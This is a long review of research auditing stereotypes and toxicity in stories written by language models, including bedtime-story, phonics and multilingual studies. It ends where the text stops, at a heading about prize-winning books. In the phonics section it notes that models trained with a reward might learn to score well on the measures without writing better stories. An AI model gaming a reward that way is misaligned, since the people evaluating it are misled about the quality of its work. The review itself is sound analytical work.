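*Biased Tales* is the most detailed of the three studies. Rooein and colleagues presented it at a language technology conference in November 2025. A typical prompt was "I am an asian parent. Write a bedtime story for my daughter." The parent could be a "mother", "father" or "parent", and the child a "daughter", "son" or "child", making nine combinations.

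Rooein and colleagues used all nine with each of 28 nationalities, six ethnicities and six religions, and once more with no culture mentioned, making 369 prompts. They sent each prompt five times to each of GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral, and had 5,531 stories after removing four that weren't in English.

Before looking for bias, the researchers checked whether the stories were suitable for children. Two measures of reading difficulty gave good results, and Perspective gave an average toxicity score of 0.06. They wrote that this "confirms the age-appropriateness and safety" of the stories. They then warned that the stories might still contain harmful implicit biases, which an inattentive parent would find harder to notice than abuse. The two statements are consistent only if "safety" means only the absence of abuse.

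The studies describe Perspective as state of the art but give no evidence that it works on stories. Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers often chose Perspective because others already used it, which made results easy to compare, and not necessarily because it was the most valid tool.

The paper reports only the average toxicity score. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives the highest score, the number of stories above a threshold, or separate averages for girls, boys or cultures. The researchers built an online viewer so that parents can browse the stories. It lists measures of reading difficulty for each story but no toxicity score.

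They also don't say how much of each story Perspective scored. They allowed the models up to 1,024 tokens per story, or roughly 4,000 characters of English. If the reported 501-character limit applied, Perspective scored about an eighth of a story that long, and a larger share of shorter ones.

Dividing a text into pieces can change its score. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, a 2023 study of ways to make language models less toxic, scored ten documents whole, in pieces of 2,000 characters and in pieces of 5,000 characters, and got different results. A hidden limit of 501 characters per piece would produce such differences, because the classifier would score more of a document when it was divided. A published average score for a set of stories is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers explain how they divided the text.

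Separate averages for each culture would have been easy to calculate, but they could have been misleading. Rooein and colleagues read 100 of the stories and found that 91 referred to the details in the prompt in their opening lines. Words like "Muslim" can raise a toxicity score by themselves, so if the stories for Muslim families had a higher average, the cause might be the classifier's bias rather than anything unpleasant in the stories.

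### Girls' hair and boys' courage

To study the characters, the researchers listed the attributes of each story's protagonist, such as "brave" or "curly blond hair". Two people did this for 1,000 stories and GPT-4o did it for the rest. The lists contained 2,536 different attributes, which the researchers sorted into physical, emotional, mental, moral and other traits.

The paper's best-known result is that appearance-related attributes were 55.26% more common for girls than for boys. That is a log ratio of 0.44, slightly more than the 0.41 in the invented collection where sons' heroes led 1.5 times as many expeditions. The paper doesn't give the two figures behind the percentage. Physical traits made up 12.7% of all attributes, so if the result compares shares of attributes, those shares might have been about 10% for boys and 15% for girls. Most of a girl's description would still concern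 her feelings, mind and morals.

Some of the gap could come from the annotation. The two human annotators' lists scored 85 on a measure of similarity, while the human and GPT-4o lists scored 75. This is reasonable agreement overall, but the researchers don't report it separately for girls and boys. If GPT-4o listed a girl's hair more readily than a boy's, it would exaggerate the gap. The researchers could test this by calculating the gap from the 1,000 human-annotated stories alone.

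The particular words follow familiar stereotypes. Across the three models, the attributes most associated with daughters included "hair", "gentle" and "loving", while those for sons included "adventurous", "hero" and "brave". The correlations were weak, mostly between 0.05 and 0.11. Some were much stronger in the stories of a single model:

| Model | Attributes associated with daughters | Attributes associated with sons |
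|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | smile (0.19), hair (0.18) | adventurous (0.19), brave (0.14) |
| Llama 3 | gentle (0.26), hair (0.26) | brave (0.24), adventurous (0.13) |
| Mixtral | beautiful (0.21), hair (0.12) | curious (0.09), brave (0.06) |

Even a correlation of 0.25 can correspond to a large difference in how often a word appears. Suppose that a third of the stories in a collection are for daughters, and that a model calls the protagonist gentle in 30% of those stories and 10% of the others. The correlation is then about 0.25, and the word is three times as common in the daughters' stories, although 70% of them don't use it.

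Some of the evidence for stereotyping is less systematic. The paper opens with two stories, one written for a daughter and titled "Moon and Little Star", the other written for a son and emphasising bravery. Rooein and colleagues interpret the title as presenting the girl as small and shiny. They may be right, but many bedtime stories are about stars, and the counts are much better evidence than one title.

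The researchers also looked for words associated with each culture. Stories for Latino families often described the hero as family-oriented, and "heritage" was associated with both African-American (0.38) and Jewish (0.48) families. Heroes in stories for atheists were "inquisitive" and open-minded. Stories about non-Western children emphasized heritage, tradition and family much more than stories about Western children did.

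In GPT-4o's stories for African-American families, the attributes most associated with the protagonist were both compliments, "strong" (0.54) and "resilient" (0.36). They closely match the words that Cheng and colleagues found in descriptions of Black women by GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. Finding the same praise in a different kind of text suggests that the association isn't caused by one particular prompt.

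The word most associated with Llama 3's stories for African-American families was "Africa", with a correlation of 0.77. The parent in the prompt was American, and nothing in the request mentioned Africa. A parent could reasonably object to even a charming story like this, because it treats an American child as a foreigner.

### Deserts for some families and magic for others

GPT-4o also classified the setting of each story. The results differed greatly by ethnicity, with 135 stories for each group:

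| Parent's ethnicity in the prompt | Desert | Forest or other greenery | Mountains | Magical or imaginary place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 1% | 67% | 1% | 26% |
| Asian | 0% | 50% | 28% | 21% |
| European-American | 0% | 50% | 7% | 41% |
| Latino | 1% | 44% | 37% | 13% |
| Middle-Eastern | 76% | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| White | 0% | 22% | 2% | 74% |

(The remaining stories took place near water or had no clear setting.)

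Deserts appeared in 103 of the 135 Middle-Eastern stories (76.3%). Most people in the Middle East live in towns and cities, although the region does have large deserts. Settings were more varied when the prompt named a country. Deserts appeared in 61% of the stories for Egyptian parents, 41% of those for Iraqi parents and only 16% of those for Iranian parents. The models could evidently produce other settings for the region, but they tended to use a desert when the prompt said only "Middle-Eastern".

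Of the 135 stories for Tajik parents, 134 took place in the mountains. This setting is accurate, since Tajikistan is one of the most mountainous countries in the world, but it is monotonous. A Tajik child who was told a new one every night would almost never hear a story set on a beach, in a city or in an enchanted castle.

The difference in magical settings, shown in the last column of the table, may matter more than the deserts. Children of white parents got a magical place in 74% of their stories, compared with 9% for children of Middle-Eastern parents. Rooein and colleagues attribute this to Western fairy tales. One could also say that the models responded to a Middle-Eastern family's ethnicity by describing a region, whereas they invented a world for a white family.

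But these figures depend on the wording of the prompts. "White" and "European-American" describe largely the same people, yet 74% of the stories for "White" had magical settings, compared with 41% for "European-American". The figures also depend on how GPT-4o classified the stories. It had to choose a single setting for each one, so an enchanted forest could have counted as either magic or greenery.

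A toxicity score contains no information about any of this. A desert is not rude, and neither is a castle in the clouds.

### Guessing the family from the story

The researchers also tested whether a program could guess the details of the prompt from the story alone, which can reveal patterns that no single word would show. They removed the words "girl", "boy" and "child" and turned each story into a list of numbers using TF-IDF, a method that gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one story but rare across the collection.

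They then trained a small neural network to make the guess. They split the stories into five parts and tested the network on each part after training it on the other four. For comparison, they calculated how often always guessing the largest group would be right.

| What the network guessed | Always naming the largest group | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's ethnicity | 16.7% | 85.2% |
| Child's gender | 33.4% | 57.7% |
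| Parent's role | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Parent's nationality | 30.9% | 73.2% |
| Developed or developing country | 53.7% | 89.2% |
| Parent's religion | 30.9% | 42.9% |

The network predicted gender correctly 57.7% of the time from three options (daughter, son and unspecified child), which is well above chance but far from reliable. It did best on GPT-4o's stories, at 66%. It predicted ethnicity correctly 85.2% of the time from six options.

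Rooein and colleagues treat these results as a measure of implicit bias, but being able to predict a family's ethnicity from a story isn't in itself harm. The prompt named the ethnicity, and the models usually mentioned it in the opening lines. They also chose matching names. The name Kofi had a correlation of 0.54 with African-American families, and Mei had a correlation of 0.45 with Asian families. A program that has learned these names can often guess the ethnicity without using the plot.

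Suppose a company writes one story about a child who rescues a lost fox, and calls the hero Kofi for African-American families, Mei for Asian families and Mateo for Latino families. The network would guess the family's ethnicity almost perfectly, even though only the name changes. Many parents would be pleased to hear a familiar name.

The test can also miss a stereotype, because it only measures differences between the groups named in the prompt. If a model put every mother in the kitchen, whoever the story was for, it would repeat a stereotype about women. The network could not detect this, because it could not use the kitchen to tell the groups apart.

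One improvement would be to repeat the test with all names and direct references to culture replaced by neutral placeholders. If accuracy for ethnicity fell from 85% to near chance (17%), names and labels would explain almost all of it. If it stayed high, the plots, settings or characters would have to differ by ethnicity too. The researchers don't report such a test, but given the table of settings, accuracy would probably stay above chance, if only because a desert is a strong clue.

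### A probable labelling error

The last three rows of the prediction table appear to have a more basic problem, because the appendix and the table of settings suggest that some stories had the wrong labels.

In the table of settings, the figures for Hindu parents are identical to those for fathers in every column. The figures for Muslim parents are likewise identical to those for mothers, and the figures for Christian parents to those for the unspecified "parent". Some word lists in the appendix repeat each other in the same way. Different groups of stories would almost never match this exactly.

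The percentages also indicate how many stories each group contained. Only 135 stories should be labelled Hindu, but the Hindu percentages fit a group of 1,710. The same is true for Muslim and Christian parents. Together, the three groups contain 4,725 more stories than they should, which is exactly the number of stories whose prompts mentioned no religion. The most likely explanation is that the researchers' data listed a default religion for those stories, with the default depending on whether the parent was a father, a mother or neither.

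The prediction test seems to have used the same labels. Always guessing the largest religion would be right 16.7% of the time if the six groups were equal, but the paper's figure is 30.9%, or 1,710 out of 5,535. The network was therefore mostly predicting the parent's role when it was meant to predict religion, and its accuracy was similar for both (42.9% for religion and 40.9% for role).

This would also explain why the network predicted religion with low accuracy. In the paper's main word list, which seems to use the right labels, "Allah" has a correlation of 0.86 with Muslim families, so a network that could use that word should have predicted religion easily. Rooein and colleagues instead suggest that the low accuracy might reflect subtler biases or less overt clues in the text.

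The nationality figures have a similar problem. The percentages for Britain, Italy and the United States fit 720 stories each instead of 135, and the combined surplus of 1,755 is exactly the number of stories whose prompts named no nationality. The researchers report that stories for Italians were the most varied of any nationality. If the Italian group included stories requested by Buddhist or Latino parents, we would expect that variety regardless of how the models wrote for Italians.

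The gender and ethnicity results show no sign of this error. The 76.3% for deserts and the 85.2% for predicting ethnicity are both consistent with groups of the right size, so the main findings about those categories stand. Later audits have used similar prompts on newer models, which tests the findings better than reanalysing one collection.

### Reading stories from small models

The third study, *Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs* (Shen, Gilda and colleagues, 2026), aimed to let schools and families generate reading practice without paying for a large model. It started from a phonics course of 129 lessons for children from kindergarten to second grade. Children practise particular sounds in each lesson, so its stories should use only words they can already sound out.

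GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B had each written ten stories for every lesson, or 2,580 in total. Shen and colleagues trained three small models (Llama 3, Granite 3.3 and Apertus) on these stories in several ways and had each trained model write 1,290 new ones. They used Detoxify to select training stories, to calculate a reward during training, and to evaluate the results.

For the selection, they kept only the 996 stories that were no worse than average on toxicity and four other measures, including reading difficulty and coherence. For the reward, they used all 2,580 stories but weighted each one by the same five measures, so that the model learned more from stories that scored better.

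The reward was the average of five measures, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. For a measure where lower is better, the converted value was (b − m)/b, where m is the story's score and b is an upper limit chosen in advance. If the limit for toxicity was 1, a story with a toxicity score of 0.06 would get 0.94 and a story with a score of 0 would get 1, so their rewards would differ by only 0.012. Even a toxicity score of 0.9 would lower the reward by only 0.18, which better readability could offset.

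The paper doesn't give the limit, and a lower one would make toxicity count for more. The average scores don't show a clear effect of either method:

| Model | Trained on all stories equally | Trained on selected stories | Trained with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Granite 3.3 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Apertus | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Granite's score fell with both methods, while Apertus's rose slightly. Two of the three models already scored so low that there was almost no room for improvement. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that they trained and evaluated the rewarded models with the same measures. A model could learn to score well on those measures without writing better stories, and they had no expert ratings to rule this out.

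The training stories by GPT-4o had an average toxicity score of 0.00, while those by Llama 3.3 averaged 0.10, higher than the average for any of the small models. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Llama 3.3's stories repeatedly featured Sam, Pam, mats, pigs and a farm. Since "pig" is a common insult online, the word may account for some of the 0.10.

### Body shaming and a gagging pig

Shen and colleagues read the stories with unusually high toxicity scores and described what they found, which the other two teams don't report doing. They found phrases such as "you're too fat", "this smells too stinky" and "the pig can gag", as well as unfriendly or threatening characters, such as rats. They found five or fewer stories with such content in each set of 1,290, and they regard all of it as a possible risk to children.

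The first phrase is a good reason to use a toxicity classifier. A character who tells another that he's too fat could upset a child, and a teacher would want to know about it before handing out the story. But "The pig can gag" is typical of phonics lessons because its words are short and have simple sounds, and a child might well enjoy it.

Someone still has to read these stories to tell which is worse, because Detoxify's scores, like Perspective's, don't measure severity. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests*, a 2025 study of social media posts about US immigration, gives this as a reason for using neither tool.

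The averages would not have revealed the problem either, since five stories scoring 0.95 would raise a set's average by only about 0.004. Granite's average of 0.06 before selection or rewards is therefore too high to come from a handful of bad stories. Many of its other stories must have had slightly raised scores, and the paper doesn't describe what was in them.

Shen and colleagues report "almost no discernible safety issues" in their abstract, but in their ethics section they write that the models should not operate without adult supervision and that the training stories may have passed on biases from the larger models that wrote them. They also call for "broader safety evaluation beyond general toxicity", but report no stereotype test of their own.

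Such a test seems worthwhile because the small models reproduced many patterns from their training stories, including frequently used names, animals and place names, and could have learned patterns in how girls and boys are described in the same way. GPT-4o wrote half of the training stories, and in the bedtime stories of Rooein and colleagues it associated "princess" with daughters (0.27) and "adventurous" with sons (0.19). Selecting stories with low toxicity scores would not have removed either association.

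The patterns could also be weaker here, because the phonics prompts didn't ask for a story for a daughter or a son, and a story of very short words leaves less room to describe anyone. In the paper's example of a good story, Pam and Pat take a bus to the zoo, a man hands Pam a map, and the children go home and tell their mother about a monkey. A single story with the mother at home doesn't show a pattern in the model's output. But the researchers generated about 15,000 stories across all their experiments, which would be enough to count how often mothers go along on trips like this one.

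## Larger audits of stereotypes in generated stories

Rooein and colleagues tested three models, only in English. Two larger audits of children's stories followed in 2026. Muthukumarana and colleagues tested 16 models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma, GPT and Claude families. These range in size from a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to commercial models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

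The researchers asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words, each with one main character and a clear moral. Each prompt named one of 12 storytellers, such as a mother, an uncle or the family doctor, one of 35 countries from which the family descended, and either a daughter or a son as the listener. The researchers requested five stories per model for every version of the prompt, or 67,200 in total, and kept 62,873 after dropping 4,327 refusals, failures and fragments. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, produced too few usable stories, so comparisons between models cover only the other 15.

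A program then counted words from published dictionaries, including one for agency and one for communion. It skipped negated words, so a hero who was "not kind" would not count as kind.

### Half a word per story

Stories for sons contained 8.5% more agency words and 6.7% fewer communion words than stories for daughters. Sons' stories had 34.88 agency words per 1,000 tokens, and daughters' stories had 32.14. (The tokens are mostly whole words because the researchers left out punctuation.) At these rates, a 200-token story would contain about 7.0 agency words for a son and 6.4 for a daughter. The table converts the other rates in the same way.

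| Kind of word | Daughter's story | Son's story | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 6.4 | 7.0 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 9.9 | 9.2 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 3.3 | 3.9 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 4.2 | 4.8 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 7.6 | 6.5 | −14.4% |
| Morality | 6.1 | 6.2 | +1.7% |
| Family | 1.0 | 1.0 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.003 | 0.007 | +112.4% |

An extra half a word is too small a difference to notice in a single story. If agency words appeared at random at these average rates, the son's story would have more of them in about 51% of pairs and the daughter's in about 39%, with ties in the rest. Real stories probably vary more than that, which would make the difference even harder to notice. Over a year of nightly stories, a daughter would hear about 2,350 agency words and a son about 200 more.

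The difference is small, but its 95% confidence interval for agency is narrow, from about 7.8% to 9.3%. As a log ratio, the difference is 0.08, about a fifth of the 0.41 in the invented expedition stories.

The career row has by far the largest percentage but the weakest evidence. The career dictionary contains only eight words, and the program found them 320 times in the whole collection, or about once in every 200 stories, so a child would rarely encounter the difference.

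Stories for sons also had plenty of kindness, with more communion words than agency words. Both kinds of words appeared in over 98% of stories for either sex, but the ratio of agency words to communion words was 16.3% higher in stories for sons than in stories for daughters.

### Differences between models, storytellers and countries

All 15 models shifted this balance in the same direction in each of the five rounds of stories. The shift was too large to put down to chance for every model except Mistral 7B, whose estimate was close to zero. Newer or more capable models are not necessarily more even-handed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newest in the set, had the largest shift, with about 49% more agency words per communion word for sons.

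Models with similar shifts could differ in the word use behind them. GPT-4.1 used agency words about equally often for daughters and sons but used fewer communion words for sons. Gemma 3 12B used communion words equally often for both but used about 10% more agency words for sons. A single bias score would make these models look alike, although a developer would have to correct different things in each.

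The direction also held for every storyteller and every country when the researchers pooled the models, but the size of the difference varied a lot. Sons' stories had about 16% more agency words when the family came from Iran, but less than 1% more when it came from the Philippines. Some combinations of model and country showed the opposite pattern. These figures describe how models respond to the name of a country, not how Iranian or Filipino parents tell stories.

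In the model's stories, whether the storyteller was a mother or a father made little difference to the gap between sons and daughters in agency and communion. It mattered more for words about sociability, which were 11% rarer for sons than for daughters when a mother told the story and 18% rarer when a father did.

Muthukumarana and colleagues also looked for the cause inside one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. They recorded the numbers the model computes as it reads a prompt, and could tell from these whether the child was a daughter or a son more than 99% of the time. They then copied the numbers from a daughter's prompt into a son's prompt, and the reverse, before the model generated each story. If those numbers controlled the vocabulary, the son's story should have shifted towards a daughter's, but the swaps had no more reliable effect than random changes of the same size. The cause may lie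 elsewhere, since they tested only three layers of the model and one position in the prompt, but nobody has yet found a change inside the model that would remove the difference.

### Word counts and human readers

To check whether the word counts reflected the content of the stories, three reviewers read 50 matched pairs. They compared the two stories in each pair on agency, communion, ability, and emphasis on work or family, using a five-point scale from "much more" in one story to "much more" in the other.

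The reviewers mostly agreed. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which here counted larger gaps between scores on the five-point scale as more disagreement. Alpha was between 0.758 and 0.797 for agency, communion, ability and family, which means the reviewers disagreed less than a quarter as much as they would have by chance. However, all three were aged 18 to 25, had engineering backgrounds and spoke Sinhala as their first language. A more varied group might have agreed less.

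The word counts matched the reviewers' judgements much less consistently. The researchers ranked the 50 pairs by the reviewers' scores and again by the difference in word counts, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.672 for communion, but only 0.249 for agency, 0.120 for family and 0.044 for ability. With 50 pairs, none of the last three is clearly different from zero.

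This makes the communion result more convincing than the agency result. Readers tend to find less warmth in a story with fewer communion words. The 8.5% difference in agency words is good evidence about vocabulary but weak evidence that the heroes of sons' stories take more initiative. A girl who slips past a sleeping troll and unties the boat shows plenty of agency, possibly without any words from the dictionary. The researchers give only the agreement and correlation figures. Reporting whether the reviewers found more agency in the sons' stories overall would have addressed this more directly.

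They also had an LLM, which they call GPT Astra-6, score the same 50 pairs using the same criteria. They compared its scores with the reviewers' median using weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does but compares two sets of scores. Their weighting counts a two-point gap twice as much as a one-point gap. Kappa ranged from 0.184 to 0.359, which indicates poor agreement. Even a very capable model, given the same story and instructions, can apparently assess the characters differently from people. An audit that relies on an LLM to judge this kind of difference needs its own comparison with human readers.

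Muthukumarana and colleagues did not compare the generated stories with stories by human authors, so their results don't show whether models stereotype more or less than existing children's books. They also did not test the stories on children, so their data cannot support their conclusion's prediction of "gradual effects on children".

### Bedtime stories in eight languages

The second audit, *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), covered fewer models but more languages. It used Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B to generate 349,920 stories in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Swahili. The prompts asked for a story of 300 to 500 words for a six-year-old girl, boy or child, and specified the parent's role, nationality, religion and social class. Native speakers adapted the prompt to each language, so the models wrote the stories directly in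 that language.

Ouyang and colleagues analyzed each story with a larger model, Qwen3 14B, instead of counting words from a dictionary. The model listed adjectives for the main character, words for the setting, and references to a culture. This let them count "brave" when it described the hero but not when it described a dragon. They used log ratios to compare how often each kind of description appeared in stories for boys and in stories for girls.

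Two graduate researchers checked the lists for 800 stories, 100 in each language. They found at least partial support in the story for 85.6% of the items, and their agreement with each other had a Cohen's kappa of 0.618. That is a reasonable result, but they checked only the items the extractor had listed. If the extractor tended to overlook a girl's courage, this check would not reveal it. They also used translation tools for languages they didn't know, which could have removed the sort of nuance they were checking.

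Both of the larger models used more communal descriptions, such as "loving" and "gentle", for girls' heroes than for boys' in every language tested. For boys' heroes, Qwen favoured words for intellect, such as "wise" and "clever", especially in Arabic and Russian. Llama 3.1 favoured words for agency, such as "adventurous", especially in Japanese and Spanish.

Settings also differed by gender. In Qwen's stories, "forest" and "river" were more typical for boys, and "kitchen" and "garden" for girls. The stories also varied by social class and religion. Markets and diligence appeared more often in stories about children of working-class parents, and creativity in stories about children of wealthy parents. Llama 3.1 tended to describe heroes in stories for Muslim families as "obedient" and "diligent", and those in stories for Christian families as affectionate and playful.

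The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had log ratios close to zero for every kind of description. Ouyang and colleagues argue that this apparent fairness reflects a lack of ability, since the model had a much smaller vocabulary and relied on stock phrases such as "family values". A model that calls every hero kind and brave will have a log ratio of zero for both words, because it describes girls and boys the same way. This is equal treatment in a narrow sense, but it is not evidence that the developers removed a bias, and there is no reason to expect the balance to last in a version that can write more varied characters.

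The same model also showed stereotypes that the gender comparison didn't measure, associating working-class families with labour and Chinese children with hard work. In Russian and Swahili, its adjectives for girls and boys differed more than the larger models' did, on a measure that ignores the direction of each difference. Differences can cancel out within a broad category such as communion, and a model that writes poorly in a language may produce many that are noise.

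The Swahili results are weak for all three models. A language detector accepted only 49.3% of the Swahili outputs as Swahili, compared with at least 95% in every other language. The researchers write that the two larger models kept up their quality in all languages, but their table contradicts this, since one of the two, Llama 3.1 8B, had the lowest Swahili rate, at 31.3%. They left the rejected stories out of the analysis, so the remaining ones may not be typical of what a Swahili-speaking parent would get.

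An English audit would have been a poor guide to Llama 3.1's behaviour in other languages. Its overall pattern of gender differences in English had little in common with the patterns in several other languages, and was sometimes closer to their opposite. Qwen's pattern was much more consistent across languages.

Adjectives for girls and boys differed more in Llama 3.1's stories in Spanish, Russian and Arabic, which have grammatical gender, than in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Grammar may explain part of this gap between the languages. Spanish speakers call a clever boy "listo" and a clever girl "lista", so a program that treated these as different words would find a difference where there is none. Grammar probably isn't the whole explanation, because the same method found no such gap in Qwen's stories.

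### General stories and a panel of raters

Neither of these audits included a judgment of whether the patterns were harmful. Le Jeune and colleagues did ask for one, but about general fiction rather than children's stories. They used 23 models to generate roughly 650,000 stories in ten languages, each about 200 words long. The characters did things like invest in the stock market, attend a protest or rob a grocery store. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as being Jewish or having a low income, and three LLMs then recorded what other facts the story gave about that character.

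The prompt asked for a story that "reveals many details" about the character's background, and suggested religion, education, immigration status and housing, among others. A model that has to specify a builder's religion and level of education has more opportunities to stereotype than one writing a simple story about a fox finding its way home.

A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom rated the 1,580 associations, with about eight people rating each one. The 15% that counted as harmful had a median rating of at least 4 out of 5. Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. In stories from 12 of the 23 models, characters who worked in business, finance or law were disproportionately Jewish. All 23 models disproportionately gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts.

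The 15% is a rough figure. The raters saw the associations stated in general terms and never read a story. Some of their ratings are hard to understand. They rated the association between living in a city and being childless among the most harmful, and the one between being a child and being homeless among the least. Eight people rated each association, so a few unusual readings of the question can decide the result. The panel was also about 90% white and may have missed stereotypes that people in other countries would recognise.

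Six of the seven authors work for Giskard AI, which tests AI systems and benefits commercially if people believe these systems need more testing. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and the team has released its stories and code so others can check them.

These results provide little evidence about whether generated stories make girls gentle and boys brave. Of the 50 associations that the panel rated most harmful, only one concerned women, linking them to administrative work, and none concerned men. But the study recorded facts such as a character's job, income and health, and had no category for personality, so it would have recorded both Elsie and Tom as children who live in the countryside.

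The study is more informative about differences between languages. When a model produced a harmful association, it did so in only one or two of the ten languages about half the time. In English, for example, the models tended to present Latin American immigrants as less educated. A few associations, such as the one between women and administrative work, appeared in all ten. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and models that users rated more highly tended to produce slightly more harmful associations.

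### Asking the model not to stereotype

Le Jeune and colleagues also tested whether a parent or developer could prevent stereotypes by adding an instruction to the prompt. They added one of two sentences to 3,555 prompts. One asked for a story with "a focus on fairness and objectivity", and the other told the model to make sure the story was unbiased and did not rely on stereotypes.

The original prompts produced 94 harmful associations that appeared in at least two models. Asking for fairness also produced 94, while forbidding stereotypes produced 81. This 14% reduction could be due to chance. When the researchers forbade stereotypes, 30 of the original associations disappeared and 17 new ones appeared. If the instruction had no effect, a split at least this favourable would still occur about 4% of the time. The researchers made three such comparisons, so they multiplied this probability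 by three. The result, 12%, is above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance.

The instruction had a clearer effect on the total number of associations, which fell by 17%, from 393 to 327. Most of these associations were harmless, so the instruction may have made the models less likely to connect facts about a character in general, without making them especially good at identifying harmful connections.

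Adding details about a character to the prompt, such as a daughter's interest in volcanoes, may reduce gender bias in the story. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) analysed about 150,000 children's stories by five models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. Prompts that mentioned stereotypical traits led to less gender bias than neutral prompts did, whichever gender the traits were associated with, although combinations of stereotypically male traits could make the bias worse. One possible explanation is that a model relies most on gender when the prompt says little else about the character.

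### Earlier models and human authors

The association between female characters and family predates all of these models. In *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, Lucy and Bamman (2021) took sentences about 2,154 characters from 402 modern works of fiction in English. They had GPT-3 continue each sentence five times and compared its continuations with what the original writer wrote next.

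The researchers used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that often occur together and estimates how much of each text belongs to each group. Stories with feminine main characters had more text about family, emotions and appearance, while those with masculine main characters had more about politics, war and machines. The family topic's share was 1.4 percentage points higher for feminine characters, which is a substantial gap because there were 50 topics and the average topic made up 2% of the text.

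Some of the gap could have come from the opening sentences, because novelists may put women in different scenes from men. Lucy and Bamman therefore looked for openings that did not reveal the character's gender and that GPT-3 had continued with "she" in one story and "he" in another. In these 7,334 paired stories, the gap for the family topic halved to 0.7 points, but the overall pattern remained.

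This is an early form of matched prompts, but it has an important weakness. GPT-3 generated the gender itself, so a plot about war might have led it to write "he". In the newer audits, the researchers set the child's gender in the prompt, so it can influence the story but cannot result from it.

GPT-3 also described feminine characters as less powerful. Even when the opening sentence showed characters who weren't masculine doing something forceful, GPT-3 described them as less powerful, on average, than masculine characters in general.

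The topics that separated feminine from masculine characters in GPT-3's stories largely separated them in the novels as well, with a correlation of 0.84. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) compared stories by a later model, GPT-3.5, with stories that people had written for the same prompts on Reddit. Both sets of stories associated female protagonists more with appearance and less with intellect than male protagonists, and portrayed them as less dominant.

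So models may largely be reproducing human habits, though that wouldn't make the habits harmless. If children's books have the same slant as generated stories, a parent who switched from one to the other would not change much. Neither study shows whether children's books have that slant, because both used fiction for a general audience.

Lucy and Bamman found that feminine characters usually scored highest on intellect, though the difference disappeared in the paired stories. The later study found the opposite. The studies used different methods and stories, so it isn't clear whether the models had changed.

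Newer models seem to include women more often than older ones did. GPT-3's stories, like the novels, had more masculine characters than feminine ones. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025), newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote stories about people in 25 occupations, and the numbers of women and men differed by only about 2%. Differences between ethnic groups were still above 10%. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of generated animal stories, describes earlier work by Spillner in which ChatGPT overrepresented women even in some occupations usually associated with men. The study suggests that developers' efforts to avoid bias may be responsible.

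A developer can correct the number of female engineers in a model's stories without changing how the model describes them. Counting characters is easier than checking descriptions, but a model that passes the count can still write gentler stories for daughters than for sons.

### Where the audits agree

The audits of children's stories had their most consistent results on warmth. Rooein and colleagues found "gentle" and "loving" in daughters' stories. Muthukumarana and colleagues found more communion words for daughters across all 35 countries and all 12 storytellers, and Ouyang and colleagues found the same tendency in both of their larger models and in every language they evaluated. Together, the three audits used a word list, an LLM and human annotators, so a fault in one method is unlikely to explain the agreement. This result also best matched the judgement of human readers.

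The traits associated with boys vary more between models. Most models used more agency words for boys, but GPT-4.1 did not, and Qwen3 8B mainly associated them with intellect. An audit that checked only whether boys were portrayed as brave could miss a model's tendency to portray boys, rather than girls, as clever.

Results vary by language in both multilingual studies, though Qwen's consistency suggests that language affects some models much more than others. A company that sells bedtime stories in Japanese therefore can't rely on an English audit of the same model and would need to test its Japanese stories.

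None of these larger audits reports toxicity scores, so they don't directly test whether a classifier would have missed what they found.

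## Evidence on how stereotyped stories affect children

The audits of generated stories did not involve children, but psychologists have tested how short stories written by people affect children's beliefs and choices. Most children also hear many ordinary books, so any effect of a generated story adds to what they have already learned from those books.

### Gender in picture books

*What might books be teaching young children about gender?* (Lewis, Cooper Borkenhagen and colleagues, 2022) examined 247 popular books for children aged five and under. In 142 of the books, the main characters were all male or all female, and two-thirds of those books were about males.

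The researchers asked 339 adults to rate words from the books on a scale from very masculine (1) to very feminine (5). When names, pronouns and words like "mom" were excluded, books with female main characters averaged 3.07 and books with male main characters 3.00. The gap is tiny, partly because most words in any book are neutral, such as "exactly".

Another 152 adults read some of the books in full and described the characters in their own words. These descriptions differed by gender much more than the word ratings did. Readers were more than twice as likely to call male characters "playful" or "fun", and more than twice as likely to call female characters "caring" or "quiet". A small difference in average word ratings can therefore go with a clear difference in how readers see the characters.

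Lewis and colleagues also trained a program to learn word associations only from which words occurred together in the books. It linked women with family, language and art, and men with careers and maths. These links were stronger than in an equally large sample of adult fiction. The program did not link women with good things and men with bad ones. The books therefore contain enough information for a learner to pick up gender stereotypes, although a child may not learn as the program does.

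The researchers estimated the gender of each book's audience by counting words such as "son" and "niece" in Amazon reviews. Books with more female characters tended to have more girls in their audience, with a correlation of 0.53. This method is indirect, but its results agreed fairly well with a survey of Canadian caregivers. Parents who ask a language model for a story for a daughter take this matching of stories to gender further, because they state the child's gender in the request.

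### Race and gender in prize-winning books

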